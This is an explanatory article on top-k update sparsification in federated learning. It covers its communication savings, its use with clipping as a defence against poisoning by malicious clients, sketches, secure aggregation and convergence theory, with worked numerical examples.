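# Top-k update sparsification in federated learning: robustness to malicious clients, communication cost and accuracy

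## Federated learning, malicious clients and top-k selection

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate phones or inside many separate institutions. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server. The server combines the changes and sends out the new model. McMahan and colleagues at Google introduced the term in 2016. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) reports that by then Google was using the method for its Gboard phone keyboard, and Apple was using it for its QuickType keyboard and to recognise "Hey Siri".

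The changes that clients upload are large. *Time-Correlated Sparsification for Communication-Efficient Federated Learning* (Ozfatura, Ozfatura and Gündüz, 2021) gives the example of VGG-16, an image-recognition network with 138 million parameters. At the usual 32 bits per number, each client would upload about 550 megabytes every round. The server must also trust the clients, because it never sees their data and cannot check that they trained honestly. Top-k sparsification keeps only the k largest entries of a change and drops or postpones the rest. Engineers first used it to reduce traffic. In 2021 researchers at Princeton, the University of Chicago and IBM also proposed it as a defence against malicious clients, but the two uses are not fully compatible.

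### One round of training

A round begins when the server picks some clients from those that are eligible, which for a phone can mean plugged in, idle and on unmetered wi-fi. These clients download the current model, a list of d numbers called its parameters. Each client then runs a few steps of stochastic gradient descent on its own data: it takes a small batch of examples, works out which way to nudge each parameter to reduce the error, nudges, and repeats. The difference between the model it ends with and the model it downloaded is its update, a vector of d numbers with one coordinate for each parameter. The server collects the updates, averages them and adds the average to the model:

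new model = old model + (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

This is federated averaging. Some versions give more weight to clients with more data. Running several local steps before each upload reduces traffic because clients upload less often.

In cross-device training, the clients are phones or other small devices. Avent and colleagues put the typical population at between a million and ten billion, with 50 to 5,000 devices in each round and 500 to 10,000 rounds. If a server draws 1,000 clients a round for 2,000 rounds from a population of ten million, about four in five devices never take part, and most of the rest take part only once. At least 5% of the devices in a round typically drop out before it ends, and the server has no lasting identifier for any device. An algorithm therefore cannot rely on data a client stored in an earlier round. *FedFOR* (2022) points out that methods that store data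 on the client mostly reduce to plain federated averaging at this scale, because the same client so rarely returns.

In cross-silo training, a few stable institutions, such as hospitals or banks, train a model together. Avent and colleagues give a range of 2 to 100 clients, and *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026) gives the same range, though *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) allows for hundreds. Every institution can take part in every round and keep records between rounds. *Federated learning in food research* (2024) adds that the participants are usually few and carefully chosen, which lowers the risk that one of them is malicious. That seems right, although an attacker can still break into the computers of a carefully chosen hospital.

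Clients also hold very different data. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the standard test sets imitate this. FEMNIST divides 805,263 images of handwritten characters by writer, another set divides Shakespeare's lines by speaking role, and Sentiment140 divides tweets by user. *SparseFed* (Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021), which proposed top-k selection as a defence, used a harsher split for its cross-device simulations on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Each simulated client held five pictures, all of the same class. An update trained on five pictures of cats pushes the model towards answering "cat", so honest updates from clients with different classes lie far apart. Many defences struggle with such data because an honest client can easily look like an outlier.

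### What a malicious client can send

The server cannot check an update against the data behind it, so a malicious client can send any d numbers. Theory papers call such a client Byzantine. According to *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), an attacker who controls a participant can also watch the global model, choose the local learning rate and number of training passes, and coordinate with other participants. One person may run many clients at once, which is called a Sybil attack. In data poisoning, the attacker only tampers with the training examples, for instance by swapping labels, and then runs the normal training program. Writing the update directly is called model poisoning, and it is at least as powerful because the attacker can send whatever update the doctored data would have produced.

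An untargeted attack tries to make the model worse in general or to stop it from converging. A targeted attack tries to make it err on chosen inputs and leave everything else alone. In the version that Panda and colleagues mostly used, the attacker takes some images, assigns each a wrong label and trains towards those labels. Attack accuracy is the share of these images on which the final model gives the attacker's answer. They also tried a backdoor, in which the model should read every handwritten 7 as a 1. An untargeted attack shows up in ordinary test accuracy. A targeted one may not, so an operator who watches only test accuracy can miss it completely. (Attacks that try to extract the clients' private data are a separate subject.)

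The simplest defence is clipping. The server sets a limit L on the Euclidean length ‖u‖ of an update, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and replaces u with

u × min(1, L / ‖u‖).

With a length limit of L = 5, the server scales an update of length 50 down to length 5 without changing its direction, and leaves an update of length 3 unchanged. If 2 out of 100 clients are malicious, they can shift the average by at most 2 × 5 / 100 = 0.1. The server has to enforce the limit because a malicious client would have no reason to follow it.

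L is hard to choose. Panda and colleagues ran a basic targeted attack on CIFAR-10 with 100 attackers among 10,000 clients. Attack accuracy was 100% with a limit of 10, 13.6% with a limit of 5, and 1.4% with a limit of 1. But the limit of 1 also reduced ordinary test accuracy to 69%, compared with 83% at the limit of 5, and stronger attacks still succeeded at the limit of 5. A fixed limit also becomes less restrictive late in training, because honest updates shrink towards zero as the learning rate falls. An attacker who uses the full permitted length can then send an update hundreds of times longer than an honest one, so Panda and colleagues also tried a limit that rises and falls with the learning rate.

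Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that resists outliers. One such rule is the coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value for each coordinate separately. If five clients send 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 9.0 for one coordinate, the average is 1.96 but the median is 0.2, and it would still be 0.2 however large the last value was. The median also excludes the contributions of an honest minority. If only one client in ten has pictures of lorries, the median for a parameter that only lorries affect will be close to zero.

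The trimmed mean discards the f largest and f smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest, where f is the number of malicious clients the operator expects. With f = 1, the trimmed mean in the example is 0.23. This method works when the attacker sends extreme values, but it does not filter out an attacker whose values look ordinary in every coordinate.

Krum compares whole updates. It sums each update's distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and uses the update with the smallest total in place of the average. This discards everything the other clients learned in that round, which badly hurts accuracy when each client has five pictures.

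Bulyan runs Krum repeatedly to select n − 2f updates that lie close to others, then takes their trimmed mean. It discards less than Krum does but needs far more computation. In experiments by Panda and colleagues, runs with Bulyan took about twenty times as long as runs with their own method.

Krum and Bulyan treat an update's distance from the others as a sign of malice, and colluding attackers can exploit this by all sending the same update. Their copies are at distance zero from one another, while honest updates from dissimilar clients lie far apart, so the malicious updates look the most typical. All four rules also need to see each client's update separately, so they don't work with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates.

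### Top-k selection and error memory

Top-k selection keeps the k coordinates of largest absolute value and sets the others to zero. Stich, Cordonnier and Jaggi (2018), in *Sparsified SGD with Memory*, define it by sorting the coordinates by size and cutting the list after the k-th. Take the six-number update

u = (0.1, −4, 0.3, 2, −0.2, 0.5).

With k = 2 the result is (0, −4, 0, 2, 0, 0). Coordinates are ranked by absolute value, so −4 comes first. The density, k/d, is 2/6 or 33%; practical systems often use 1% or less. The squared length of u is 20.39, and the two surviving coordinates contribute 20, or 98%. Two coordinates picked at random would keep a third of the squared length on average.

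The method works well only if a few coordinates carry most of an update's length, as they often do in neural networks. *An Efficient Statistical-based Gradient Compression Technique for Distributed Training Systems* (2021) reports measurements on ResNet-20, a small image network whose gradient (the vector used for a single training step) has 269,722 coordinates. Sorted by size, the coordinates fell off as a power law with an exponent above 0.7 at the beginning, middle and end of training. If a vector followed the 0.7 curve exactly, its largest 1% of coordinates would hold about 97% of the squared length, and its largest 0.1% about 92%. *FedPGT* (2026) found a similar power-law shape in federated clients' gradients, which became concentrated on fewer coordinates as training proceeded.

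A server may select coordinates from the average of the clients' gradients, so it also matters how concentrated that average is. *Communication-Efficient Federated Learning over Wireless Channels via Gradient Sketching* (2024) plotted a single client's gradient and the server's average on two large benchmark datasets, KDD10 and KDD12, and estimated by eye that fewer than 3,000 coordinates were significant. *Neurotoxin* (2022), a paper on backdoor attacks, treats it as known from earlier experiments that very few coordinates hold most of the length of the average of honest clients' gradients.

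The strength of the effect varies a good deal. On gradients from least-squares and logistic-regression problems, *Better Methods and Theory for Federated Learning* (2022) found that the top five coordinates kept only three to five times as much squared length as five random ones. Shi, Chu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Top-k Sparsification in Distributed Deep Learning*, found bell-shaped distributions with most coordinates near zero in several kinds of neural network, and inferred that the top 0.1% should keep nearly all the length. That much concentration requires tails much heavier than those of the normal curve. In a long vector of normally distributed numbers, the top 0.1% hold only about 1.3% of the squared length, and the top 1% about 8.5%. The concentration is therefore worth measuring for each model.

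Permanently discarding the small coordinates harms training. Stich and colleagues note that a parameter whose coordinate is always small might never be updated. On some specially constructed problems, training diverges without a remedy. The usual remedy is error feedback, also called error memory, which stores everything left out so far in a vector m that starts at zero. Each round has four steps.

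1. Add the memory to the new update: a = m + u.
2. Select the top k coordinates of a.
3. Apply (or send) the selected coordinates.
4. Store the remainder as the new memory: m = a − topₖ(a).

After the first round of the example, the memory is (0.1, 0, 0.3, 0, −0.2, 0.5). The next update is (0.1, −0.5, 0.4, 0.2, −0.1, 0.3). Without memory, selection would pick the second and third coordinates. Adding the memory to the update gives (0.2, −0.5, 0.7, 0.2, −0.3, 0.8), so selection picks the third and sixth instead. The new memory is (0.2, −0.5, 0, 0.2, −0.3, 0). The sixth coordinate was not among the two largest in either round's update, but its values in the two rounds had the same sign and their sum was large enough to be selected.

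This scheme discards nothing, since the changes applied so far plus the memory always equal the sum of all the updates. However, the delay has no fixed limit, so a coordinate's update may be applied long after it was computed, when the model has already changed.

### Three places to select

Papers on top-k selection often describe quite different systems, because the selection can happen in three places.

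| | What determines which parameters change | Link that carries less data | Where error memory sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server-side selection | The server, from the average of all updates | Download | On the server |
| Client-side selection | Each client, for its own update | Upload | On each client |
| Shared mask | The server, before upload | Both | On each client, if anywhere |

In basic server-side selection, every client still uploads all d numbers, and Panda and colleagues acknowledge that this does not save communication. To shrink the upload, they use FetchSGD, a 2020 method in which each client sends a sketch, a compressed table from which the server can approximately recover the largest coordinates. The server can add sketches together, so it can estimate the top k of the average without receiving a full update. The download is smaller only for clients that already hold the previous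 model and need just the k changed parameters. A phone that takes part once has to download the whole model. On accuracy, *Federated Learning over Wireless Networks* (2021) argues that selecting from the sum of the gradients performs best but is not always feasible.

In the classical form of top-k, each client selects its own k values and sends them with their positions, which add overhead, as *Regularized Top-$k$* (2025) also notes. Clients with different data pick different coordinates, so the average has more than k non-zero entries. With no overlap, a hundred clients at a density of 1% could change every parameter in the model, and the download would be no smaller than without sparsification. Ozfatura and colleagues count this mismatch between clients' selections among the main drawbacks of the method. The error memory must also be stored on the client, so it goes unused if a cross-device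 client never returns.

A shared mask avoids the mismatch because all clients use the same k coordinates, and it removes the need to send positions. Ozfatura and colleagues build each round's mask from the coordinates that changed most in the last global update. Because the same parameters would otherwise keep being selected, they also let each client add a few coordinates of its own. *Constrained Differentially Private Federated Learning for Low-bandwidth Devices* (2021) instead fixes one set of parameters, for example with the help of a public dataset, and the clients exchange only those for the rest of training.

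The three arrangements give an attacker very different opportunities. Suppose nine honest clients send the vector u from the earlier example, and a tenth, malicious client tries to raise the fifth parameter by sending (0, 0, 0, 0, 4.5, 0). This update is no longer than an honest one, so clipping at that length leaves it unchanged. The average of the ten is (0.09, −3.6, 0.27, 1.8, 0.27, 0.45). Server-side selection with k = 2 applies only the second and fourth coordinates, so the fifth parameter does not change. Under client-side selection, the malicious client selects its fifth coordinate, the honest clients send nothing for that coordinate, and the server adds 4.5 / 10 = 0.45 to the parameter. A shared mask that covers the second and fourth coordinates also protects the fifth parameter, but the attacker knows the mask in advance and can put its whole permitted length into the two coordinates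 that the server will apply.

### From saving traffic to stopping attackers

Early work on gradient sparsification assumed that every machine was trustworthy and had each one trim its own gradient, which is client-side selection. In 2015 Nikko Strom trained speech-recognition networks across rented graphics processors and sent only the gradient entries above a threshold. In 2017 Alham Fikri Aji and Kenneth Heafield instead sent a fixed share of the entries, choosing the largest. In 2018 Lin and colleagues introduced Deep Gradient Compression, which added a correction for momentum (the running average of past steps that most training uses) to limit the loss of accuracy. The same year, Stich and colleagues published what they believed to be the first convergence proof for selection with error memory.

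Panda and colleagues moved the selection to the server and used it as a defence against malicious clients. They released their method, SparseFed, in December 2021 and published it at the AISTATS conference as *SparseFed* (2022). Each client clips its own update before upload, and the server averages the clipped updates, adds the error memory and applies only the top k coordinates. A malicious client could ignore the clipping limit unless the server also enforced it. Panda and colleagues knew of no earlier work that used selection on the averaged update as a defence. They reason that an attacker's goal differs from that of most honest clients, so the coordinates the attacker needs to change are usually ones that honest clients do not push. Those coordinates stay small in the average, and the server does not select them.

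The argument depends on clipping, which limits the length of each client's update. Without a limit, an attacker could multiply its update by a thousand and fill the top k by itself. When Panda and colleagues switched clipping off, selection alone did not stop the attack. With clipping, an update of length 5 changes each coordinate by 0.05 if it is spread evenly over 10,000 coordinates, and by 0.5 if it is spread evenly over 100. The attacker must therefore either change many parameters by too little to be selected or change a few by more and hope that a few are enough.

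Top-k selection doesn't always block an attack, because the attack might work through parameters that honest clients push anyway. Error memory can also help the attacker. In the ten-client example, the fifth coordinate's 0.27 stays in the server's memory, and an attacker who returns every round can add to it until it is large enough to be selected. Selection can't distinguish a malicious minority from an honest one either. A writer with unusual handwriting, or the few clients with pictures of lorries, may need parameters that nobody else pushes, and the server will postpone their contributions too.

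Several kinds of evidence help show whether the claim holds and what drawbacks the defence has. Arithmetic gives the number of bits saved at a given density. Theorems can establish whether training still converges and how far an attacker can move the final model (the certified radius), but they depend on assumptions that real clients may not meet. Most evidence about attacks comes from simulation, where a defence can score well simply because the attack was weak. Large training runs and deployed systems test whether the approach works at full scale.

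## How much communication top-k selection saves

Panda and colleagues ran most of their experiments on a ResNet9, a small image network with 6,568,640 parameters. At 32 bits per number, a full update for this network takes 26.3 MB. A client that keeps only the 50,000 largest coordinates, a density of 0.76%, sends 131 times fewer values. The saving in communication is smaller than this ratio, d/k, because the client must also indicate which parameters the values belong to.

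### The upload, bit by bit

A position between 1 and 6,568,640 takes 23 bits, so each kept coordinate takes 55 bits, 32 for its value and 23 for its position. The whole message is 50,000 × 55 / 8 = 343,750 bytes (344 kB), 76 times smaller than the full update.

A plain list of positions wastes space, because it also records an order that makes no difference to the server. The client only has to name one set of k positions out of all the possible sets, which takes

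log₂ (d choose k) ≈ k × log₂(2.718 × d / k) bits.

Here that is about 424,000 bits, or 8.5 bits per position instead of 23. If all sets of positions are equally likely, no code can use fewer bits on average.

A simple method called Golomb coding gets very close. The client sorts the positions and sends the gaps between neighbours, which average 131. It divides each gap by 64, writes the quotient as that many ones followed by a zero, and writes the remainder in six bits. A gap of 150 has quotient 2 and remainder 22, so it takes three bits plus six, or nine in total. For randomly scattered positions the average is 8.6 bits, and the message shrinks to 254 kB. If the selected coordinates cluster in a few layers, a code that adapts to the clusters could save more.

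The values now make up four fifths of the message, so the next step is to round them. Sparse ternary compression, which Felix Sattler and colleagues proposed in 2019, takes this almost as far as it can go. The client sends only the sign of each kept coordinate, plus a single number for the average size of them all, and it Golomb-codes the positions. Its error memory stores the rounding errors along with the coordinates it left out. (SparseLoCo, a 2025 method for training large language models, similarly combines top-k selection with two-bit values.)

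| What the client sends | Size | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| All coordinates, 32 bits each | 26.3 MB | 1× |
| All coordinates, sign only | 821 kB | 32× |
| Top 50,000, 32-bit values, 23-bit positions | 344 kB | 76× |
| Top 50,000, 32-bit values, Golomb-coded positions | 254 kB | 104× |
| Top 50,000, 8-bit values, Golomb-coded positions | 104 kB | 253× |
| Top 50,000, signs and one average size, Golomb-coded positions | 60 kB | 439× |

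In the last row, positions take up nine tenths of the message, so further rounding would barely shrink it. A fair comparison includes the second row, because a client can round its numbers without selecting any. Sending one sign per coordinate already makes the message 32 times smaller than the uncompressed update. Top-k selection reduces it by a further factor of 14, which is much less than the total factor of 439. All these figures are for a single round, and the saving is smaller if compression makes training take more rounds.

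The time this saves depends on connection speed. *FetchSGD* (Rothchild et al., 2020) assumes that clients have slow links of about 1 megabit per second, a figure from a 2010 study. At that speed, the full update takes three and a half minutes to upload, and the 344 kB version takes under three seconds. At 100 megabits per second, the full update takes 2.1 seconds, and a phone may well spend longer than that on training.

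### The download

With client-side selection, the average that the server sends back can be far larger than any one client's upload. Suppose 100 clients each send 50,000 coordinates, or 0.76% of the model, and their positions are independent across clients. The chance that no client sends a given coordinate is (1 − 0.0076)¹⁰⁰, or 47%, so the average has non-zero entries for about 53% of the model, or 3.5 million parameters. Sending a 23-bit position with each entry would make the download 24.1 MB, barely smaller than the full model. Using one bit per model parameter to mark which ones changed takes less space at this density, but the download is still 14.9 MB.

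Real clients don't choose positions independently, but assuming that they do can be a fair approximation. *OLIVE* (Kato, Cao and Yoshikawa, 2022) cites earlier work that found little overlap between clients' top-k positions on real data, especially when the clients' data differed. When Rothchild and colleagues gave each simulated client pictures from a single class, client-side selection left the download almost the same size. Sparse ternary compression avoids this by having the server compress the average in the same way as the clients compress their updates before sending it out. The server keeps a second error memory for what it drops.

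With server-side selection, a client that has the previous model can update it by downloading 344 kB. A client that has missed 100 rounds may need up to 5 million coordinates, three quarters of the model. Rothchild and colleagues suggest that clients that are not taking part download each round's changes as they appear. But after 77 rounds such a client would have downloaded more than the whole 26.3 MB model, and over the 2,400 rounds that Panda and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 it would download 825 MB. A phone that takes part once is better off downloading the whole model when the server picks it.

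This changes only at much lower densities. Panda and colleagues also tested k = 1,000, at which 2,400 rounds can change at most 37% of the parameters. Their clients and server generate the same starting model from a shared random seed, so even a new client could in principle rebuild that model and download only the parameters that have changed since. By the end of training, this would reduce the download by somewhat less than a factor of three, which is still modest. The download saving therefore mostly disappears in cross-device training, while a hospital that takes part in every round would get all of it.

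Home connections usually download much faster than they upload, which makes the loss less serious. Rothchild and colleagues therefore consider upload compression more important than download compression.

### Sketches: a smaller upload for server-side selection

Plain server-side selection, the form proposed as a defence under the name SparseFed, does not reduce upload size. Every client sends its full 26.3 MB update, so the server receives 2.6 GB in a round with 100 clients. None of the reductions for top-k messages in the table above applies to this version.

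FetchSGD avoids the problem with a Count Sketch, a data structure that Charikar, Chen and Farach-Colton published in 2002 for finding frequent items in data streams. The sketch is a table of counters with a few rows and many columns. In each row, a fixed random rule assigns every coordinate of the vector to one counter and gives it a plus or minus sign. Many coordinates share a counter because the table has far fewer counters than the vector has coordinates. To store a vector, the client adds each coordinate's value to its counter in every row, or subtracts it if the sign is minus.

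To estimate a coordinate, the server reads its counter in each row, undoes the sign and takes the median of the results. For example, the server might use a sketch with three rows to estimate the second coordinate of the earlier vector u = (0.1, −4, 0.3, 2, −0.2, 0.5).

- In the first row, it shares a counter with the third coordinate, which has a minus sign, and the fifth, which has a plus sign. The counter holds −4 − 0.3 − 0.2 = −4.5.
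- In the second row, it shares a counter with the fourth coordinate, and both have plus signs. The counter holds −4 + 2 = −2.
- In the third row, it has a minus sign and shares a counter with the first coordinate, which has a plus sign. The counter holds 4 + 0.1 = 4.1, which gives an estimate of −4.1.

The median is −4.1, close to the true value of −4, even though the second row's estimate was badly wrong. Estimates of small coordinates are much less accurate, because the other numbers in their counters can easily outweigh them. This does little harm if the server needs only the largest coordinates. To find every coordinate larger than a fraction τ of the vector's length, with an error of at most a fraction ε of that length, the table needs a number of counters proportional to log(d) / (ε²τ²). The table therefore has to be very large if no coordinate makes up a sizeable share of the length.

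Each counter is a sum, so if all clients use the same random rules, adding their sketches counter by counter gives exactly the sketch of the summed vector. Top-k selection doesn't have this property, since the largest coordinates of a sum may not be among the largest coordinates of any of its parts. A coordinate that is slightly positive for every client can therefore survive in a sum of sketches, whereas every client would drop it under top-k selection.

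In each round of FetchSGD, the server averages the clients' tables and adds the result to a running momentum table. It then adds the momentum table to a second table, which stores the error, estimates the coordinates from this error table and applies the k largest to the model. Finally, it removes those k coordinates from the error table. The theoretical version of the algorithm does this by subtracting their sketch, but Rothchild and colleagues found training more stable when they set the affected counters to zero. Clients store nothing between rounds, so the method also suits phones that take part only once.

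Their largest test fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on conversations divided among 17,568 simulated clients. Each client took part once. The table gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model's prediction is spread over at each step. Lower is better.

| Method | Perplexity | Upload reduction | Download reduction | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
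| No compression | 14.9 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| FetchSGD, k = 50,000, larger sketch | 14.8 | 10× | 2.4× | 3.9× |
| FetchSGD, k = 25,000, smaller sketch | 15.8 | 100× | 3.8× | 7.3× |
| Client-side selection, k = 500,000 | 17.1 | 248× | 3.6× | 7.1× |
| Client-side selection, k = 50,000 | 19.3 | 2,490× | 30.3× | 60× |
| Federated averaging, 2 local steps | 16.3 | 2× | 2× | 2× |
| Federated averaging, 5 local steps | 20.1 | 5× | 5× | 5× |

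FetchSGD matched uncompressed training with a tenth of the upload. At a total saving of about seven times, it also did clearly better than client-side selection, which had no use for error memory because no client came back. (The upload figures imply that both sketches had only a single row, so there was no median to take.)

The download limits the total saving. The full model is about 500 MB, so with the smaller sketch a client would upload 5 MB and download 130 MB. Sending 25,000 of 124 million coordinates would cut the download by a factor of nearly 5,000, so the 3.8-fold reduction evidently includes everything that had changed by the time a client joined. Client-side selection with k = 50,000 had a much smaller download than FetchSGD here, unlike in the image experiments. Perhaps the same coordinates were selected repeatedly because there was no error memory to bring up new ones, so less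 of the model changed. The method's perplexity suggests that too little changed.

Rothchild and colleagues counted only the values sent, not their positions, an assumption they call unrealistic. With 27-bit positions, the 2,490 in the table would fall to about 1,350. The upload figures for FetchSGD need no such correction because a client sends the whole table of counters in a fixed order.

FetchSGD also did better than both alternatives on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where many runs with client-side selection failed to converge. On FEMNIST, the handwriting data, client-side selection with momentum on the server did better than FetchSGD. Only three clients took part in each FEMNIST round, each with about 200 images. The advantage of sketches seems to depend on having many clients with little data each, which is also where adding up their updates helps most.

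Panda and colleagues reported that combining FetchSGD with clipping reduced overall communication by a factor of 10 with k = 50,000, while still blocking their attack. For the ResNet9, that means each client uploads and downloads a total of about 5 MB per round instead of 53 MB. A factor of 10 is a better estimate of how much communication the defence saves than 76 or 131.

The server must still enforce the clipping limit, but with sketches it never receives the update, so it would have to limit the magnitude of the table's counters instead. This should be feasible, because the sum of the squared counters in any one row estimates the update's squared length.

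### Secure aggregation and the positions

The usual secure aggregation protocol reveals only the sum of the updates. Every pair of clients agrees on a random number for each coordinate, which one client adds and the other subtracts, so the numbers cancel when the server adds up all the updates. This fails when each client selects its own coordinates. If one client sends coordinates 2 and 4 and another sends 3 and 4, their random numbers cancel only for coordinate 4, and the sums for 2 and 3 are useless. A shared mask, which makes all clients send the same coordinates, solves this, but clients can then no longer choose their own largest coordinates.

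Hiding the values but not the positions isn't safe either. Which coordinates of an update are largest depends on the client's training data, and Kato and colleagues showed how much an observer can learn from their positions. They considered a server that processes updates inside a protected area of its processor, where the operator cannot read the data. The operator may still be able to see which memory addresses the program uses, and those correspond to the positions. The operator also has the model from every round and some test data covering all the classes, and can use them to train a classifier to recognise which classes lead to which positions.

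In an experiment on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of pictures, each client had pictures from two classes and sent 1.25% of its coordinates. The attack identified those classes with about 90% accuracy or better, which would be a serious leak if the classes were diagnoses. To fix this, Kato and colleagues make the program access memory in a pattern that doesn't depend on the data, which took a few seconds for a model with a million parameters.

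Clover, the system in Xu, Zheng and Hua's *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025), uses three servers that must not collude, instead of special hardware. A client splits each value into three random-looking shares that add up to it, and gives each server two of the three. To hide the positions of its k selected values, the client moves them to the front of a vector of zeros and works out the rearrangement that would put them back. It then splits this rearrangement into three successive shuffles. Two are random, so the client can send a short seed for each. From the third it sends only the k entries that move the selected values, since the rest just move zeros. The servers carry out the shuffles on the shares, and no server knows all three shuffles.

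In total, the client sends eight 61-bit numbers per kept coordinate, plus a few seeds. For the ResNet9 with k = 50,000, this comes to 3.05 MB, which is nine times the size of the unprotected message but 8.6 times smaller than a full 32-bit update. In Xu and colleagues' test, with an 11-million-parameter network and a density of 0.5%, ten clients together sent 32.5 MB per round, about 13 times less than ten full updates.

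This adds traffic and processing time for the servers. In the same test, each server exchanged about 1.95 GB per round with the others, and processing took three minutes. With checks that detect a cheating server, these rose to 5.2 GB and eleven minutes. Lowering the density didn't reduce either figure, because the servers work with full-length vectors. Traffic also grows in proportion to the number of clients, so 100 clients would need roughly 20 to 50 GB per server per round. The times were measured on a single workstation with an emulated 100 Mbit/s link and a 40 ms delay, so they could differ on a real network. Clover protects clients from the servers, but Xu and colleagues explicitly leave malicious clients out of scope.

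*Secure Aggregation with Top-K Sparsification in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Tang, Zhu and Tang, June 2026) describes a scheme that needs no central server. Each client broadcasts its k values with random numbers added, together with their positions in a secretly shuffled order. The clients still connected then broadcast a second message, which lets everyone remove the random numbers from the sum and undo the shuffles. The scheme tolerates clients that drop out, and up to T colluding clients learn nothing beyond the sum and their own data.

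The first message is small, but the second has length d / (U − T), where d is the length of a full update, U is the minimum number of clients that must remain, and T is the maximum number that may collude. Tang and colleagues used U = 5 and T = 3 in their experiment, so each client's second message was half as long as a full update, even though the density was 1%. The saving during a round is therefore less than a factor of two. It would be larger with more clients. For example, if 100 remained and at most 50 colluded, the second message would be 2% as long as a full update.

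The preparation requires far more communication. Before the round, each client has to share its shuffle with the others as a d × d table. For a network with 270,000 parameters, about the size of the ResNet-20 that Tang and colleagues trained, the formulas give some 73 billion numbers for each recipient, or about 290 GB at 32 bits per number. The random numbers and shuffles also need replacing after each use. They acknowledge that the preparation is a burden for large models and suggest replacing the tables with short seeds, which would weaken the security guarantee. Tang and colleagues report accuracy close to that of training without secure aggregation, even when half the clients dropped out, but no measurements of traffic. They show that secure top-k aggregation of this kind is possible, but not that it saves communication overall.

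Server-side selection avoids the conflict, because the server needs only the sum of the updates or sketches, and every client sends values for the same entries. Clipping is still a problem, because the server cannot check the length of an update it never sees. Panda and colleagues outline a solution in which each client attaches a cryptographic proof that its update is within the limit. They estimate that a recent phone could produce the proof in under 30 seconds, and that checking the lengths of 100 updates would take about 1 MB of data and two milliseconds. They did not implement this solution, and they leave a full security proof to future work.

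## Convergence theorems: what top-k selection costs in training

Top-k sparsification reduces communication, but training may never reach a good model if clients select their own coordinates without error memory. This can happen even with only three clients and three parameters.

### A case where training diverges

Beznosikov, Horváth and colleagues (2020), in *On Biased Compression for Distributed Learning*, give three clients the loss functions

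fᵢ(x) = (aᵢ · x)² + ‖x‖² / 4

with a₁ = (−3, 2, 2), a₂ = (2, −3, 2) and a₃ = (2, 2, −3). The best model for every client is x = (0, 0, 0), so the clients do not even disagree about where training should end. Training starts at (t, t, t) for some positive t, where the gradients are

- client 1: (−5.5t, 4.5t, 4.5t)
- client 2: (4.5t, −5.5t, 4.5t)
- client 3: (4.5t, 4.5t, −5.5t)

The average gradient is 7t/6 in every coordinate. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient times a step size s, so without compression all three parameters would shrink towards zero, as they should.

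Under client-side top-1 selection, each client sends only its −5.5t. The server's average is then −11t/6 in every coordinate, and subtracting s times this average multiplies every parameter by 1 + 11s/6. The three parameters remain equal, so every later step multiplies them by the same factor. With s = 0.05, they grow by 9.2% per step and reach about 6,400 times their starting size after 100 steps. Each client's largest value is in the coordinate where the other two clients' values have the opposite sign. Those two values are slightly smaller in magnitude, so no client sends them.

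Top-1 selection converges on the same problem if the server does the selecting. The server averages the gradients first, gets 7t/6 in every coordinate, and applies any one of the three, which moves that parameter towards zero. Selecting from the average gradient is mathematically the same as training on a single machine with one loss function. Beznosikov and colleagues prove that top-k selection without memory converges in that case if the loss is smooth and bowl-shaped. For this example with s = 0.05, their theorem guarantees that the loss falls by at least 1.9% per step, to at most 14% of its starting value after 100 steps.

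Error memory also stops client-side selection from diverging. After the first round, client 1 has 4.5st in memory for each of the two coordinates it left out. If the step is small, the next gradient is almost the same, so those two coordinates grow to about 9st and exceed the 5.5st of the first. Each client now sends one of its positive coordinates, and the parameters fall by 3st on average, which more than undoes the first round's rise of 1.83st. Horváth and Richtárik (2020), in *A Better Alternative to Error Feedback for Communication-Efficient Distributed Learning*, ran this example and confirmed that memory stops the divergence. They found considerably faster convergence with a random scheme that favours large coordinates and scales up those it sends, so that the message is correct on average.

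Similar examples exist for any k below half of d, but the construction needs one client for every possible set of k coordinates, which is far too many for a real network. Training can also get stuck without diverging. If three clients start with the gradients (1, 4), (−1, −2) and (1, −2), then under top-1 selection the clients send 4, −2 and −2 for the second coordinate. These cancel, so the model never moves, although the first coordinate of the average gradient is not zero.

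### How much top-k selection is sure to keep

Most convergence proofs use a single fact about the compression method C, called the contraction property. For some δ between 0 and 1, and for every vector x,

‖C(x) − x‖² ≤ (1 − δ) ‖x‖².

In other words, compression keeps at least a share δ of the squared length. For top-k selection, δ is at least k/d. The k largest squared coordinates average at least as much as all d of them, so their sum is at least k/d of the total. The worst case is a vector whose coordinates all have the same magnitude, where the share kept is exactly k/d.

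Choosing k of the d coordinates at random also keeps k/d of the squared length on average, so a theorem that uses only the contraction property cannot explain why top-k usually works better than random selection.

The property also does not bound the error of an average of compressed vectors. In the three-client example, each client's message keeps 43% of the squared length of its gradient, more than the guaranteed third. But the average message differs from the average gradient by 3t in every coordinate, and the squared length of this error is 6.6 times that of the average gradient.

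### The theorem for error memory

Stich and colleagues' 2018 proof covered bowl-shaped (strongly convex) loss functions. Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues (2019), in *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes*, extended the theory to non-convex losses such as those of neural networks. Their theorem concerns one machine that takes stochastic gradient steps of size s, with error memory and any compression method that has the contraction property. The smallest expected value of ‖∇f‖², the squared length of the true gradient, up to step T is at most

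2F / (s(T + 1)) + sHG² / 2 + 4s²H²G²(1 − δ) / δ².

F is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. H bounds how fast the gradient can change as the model's parameters change, and G² bounds the expected squared length of a stochastic gradient. A small gradient means that the loss is nearly flat at the current parameters, but it doesn't guarantee a good model.

The first term reflects how far training still has to go, and it shrinks with more steps. The second comes from the noise of small batches. Both also appear in training without compression. The third comes from compression and disappears when δ = 1.

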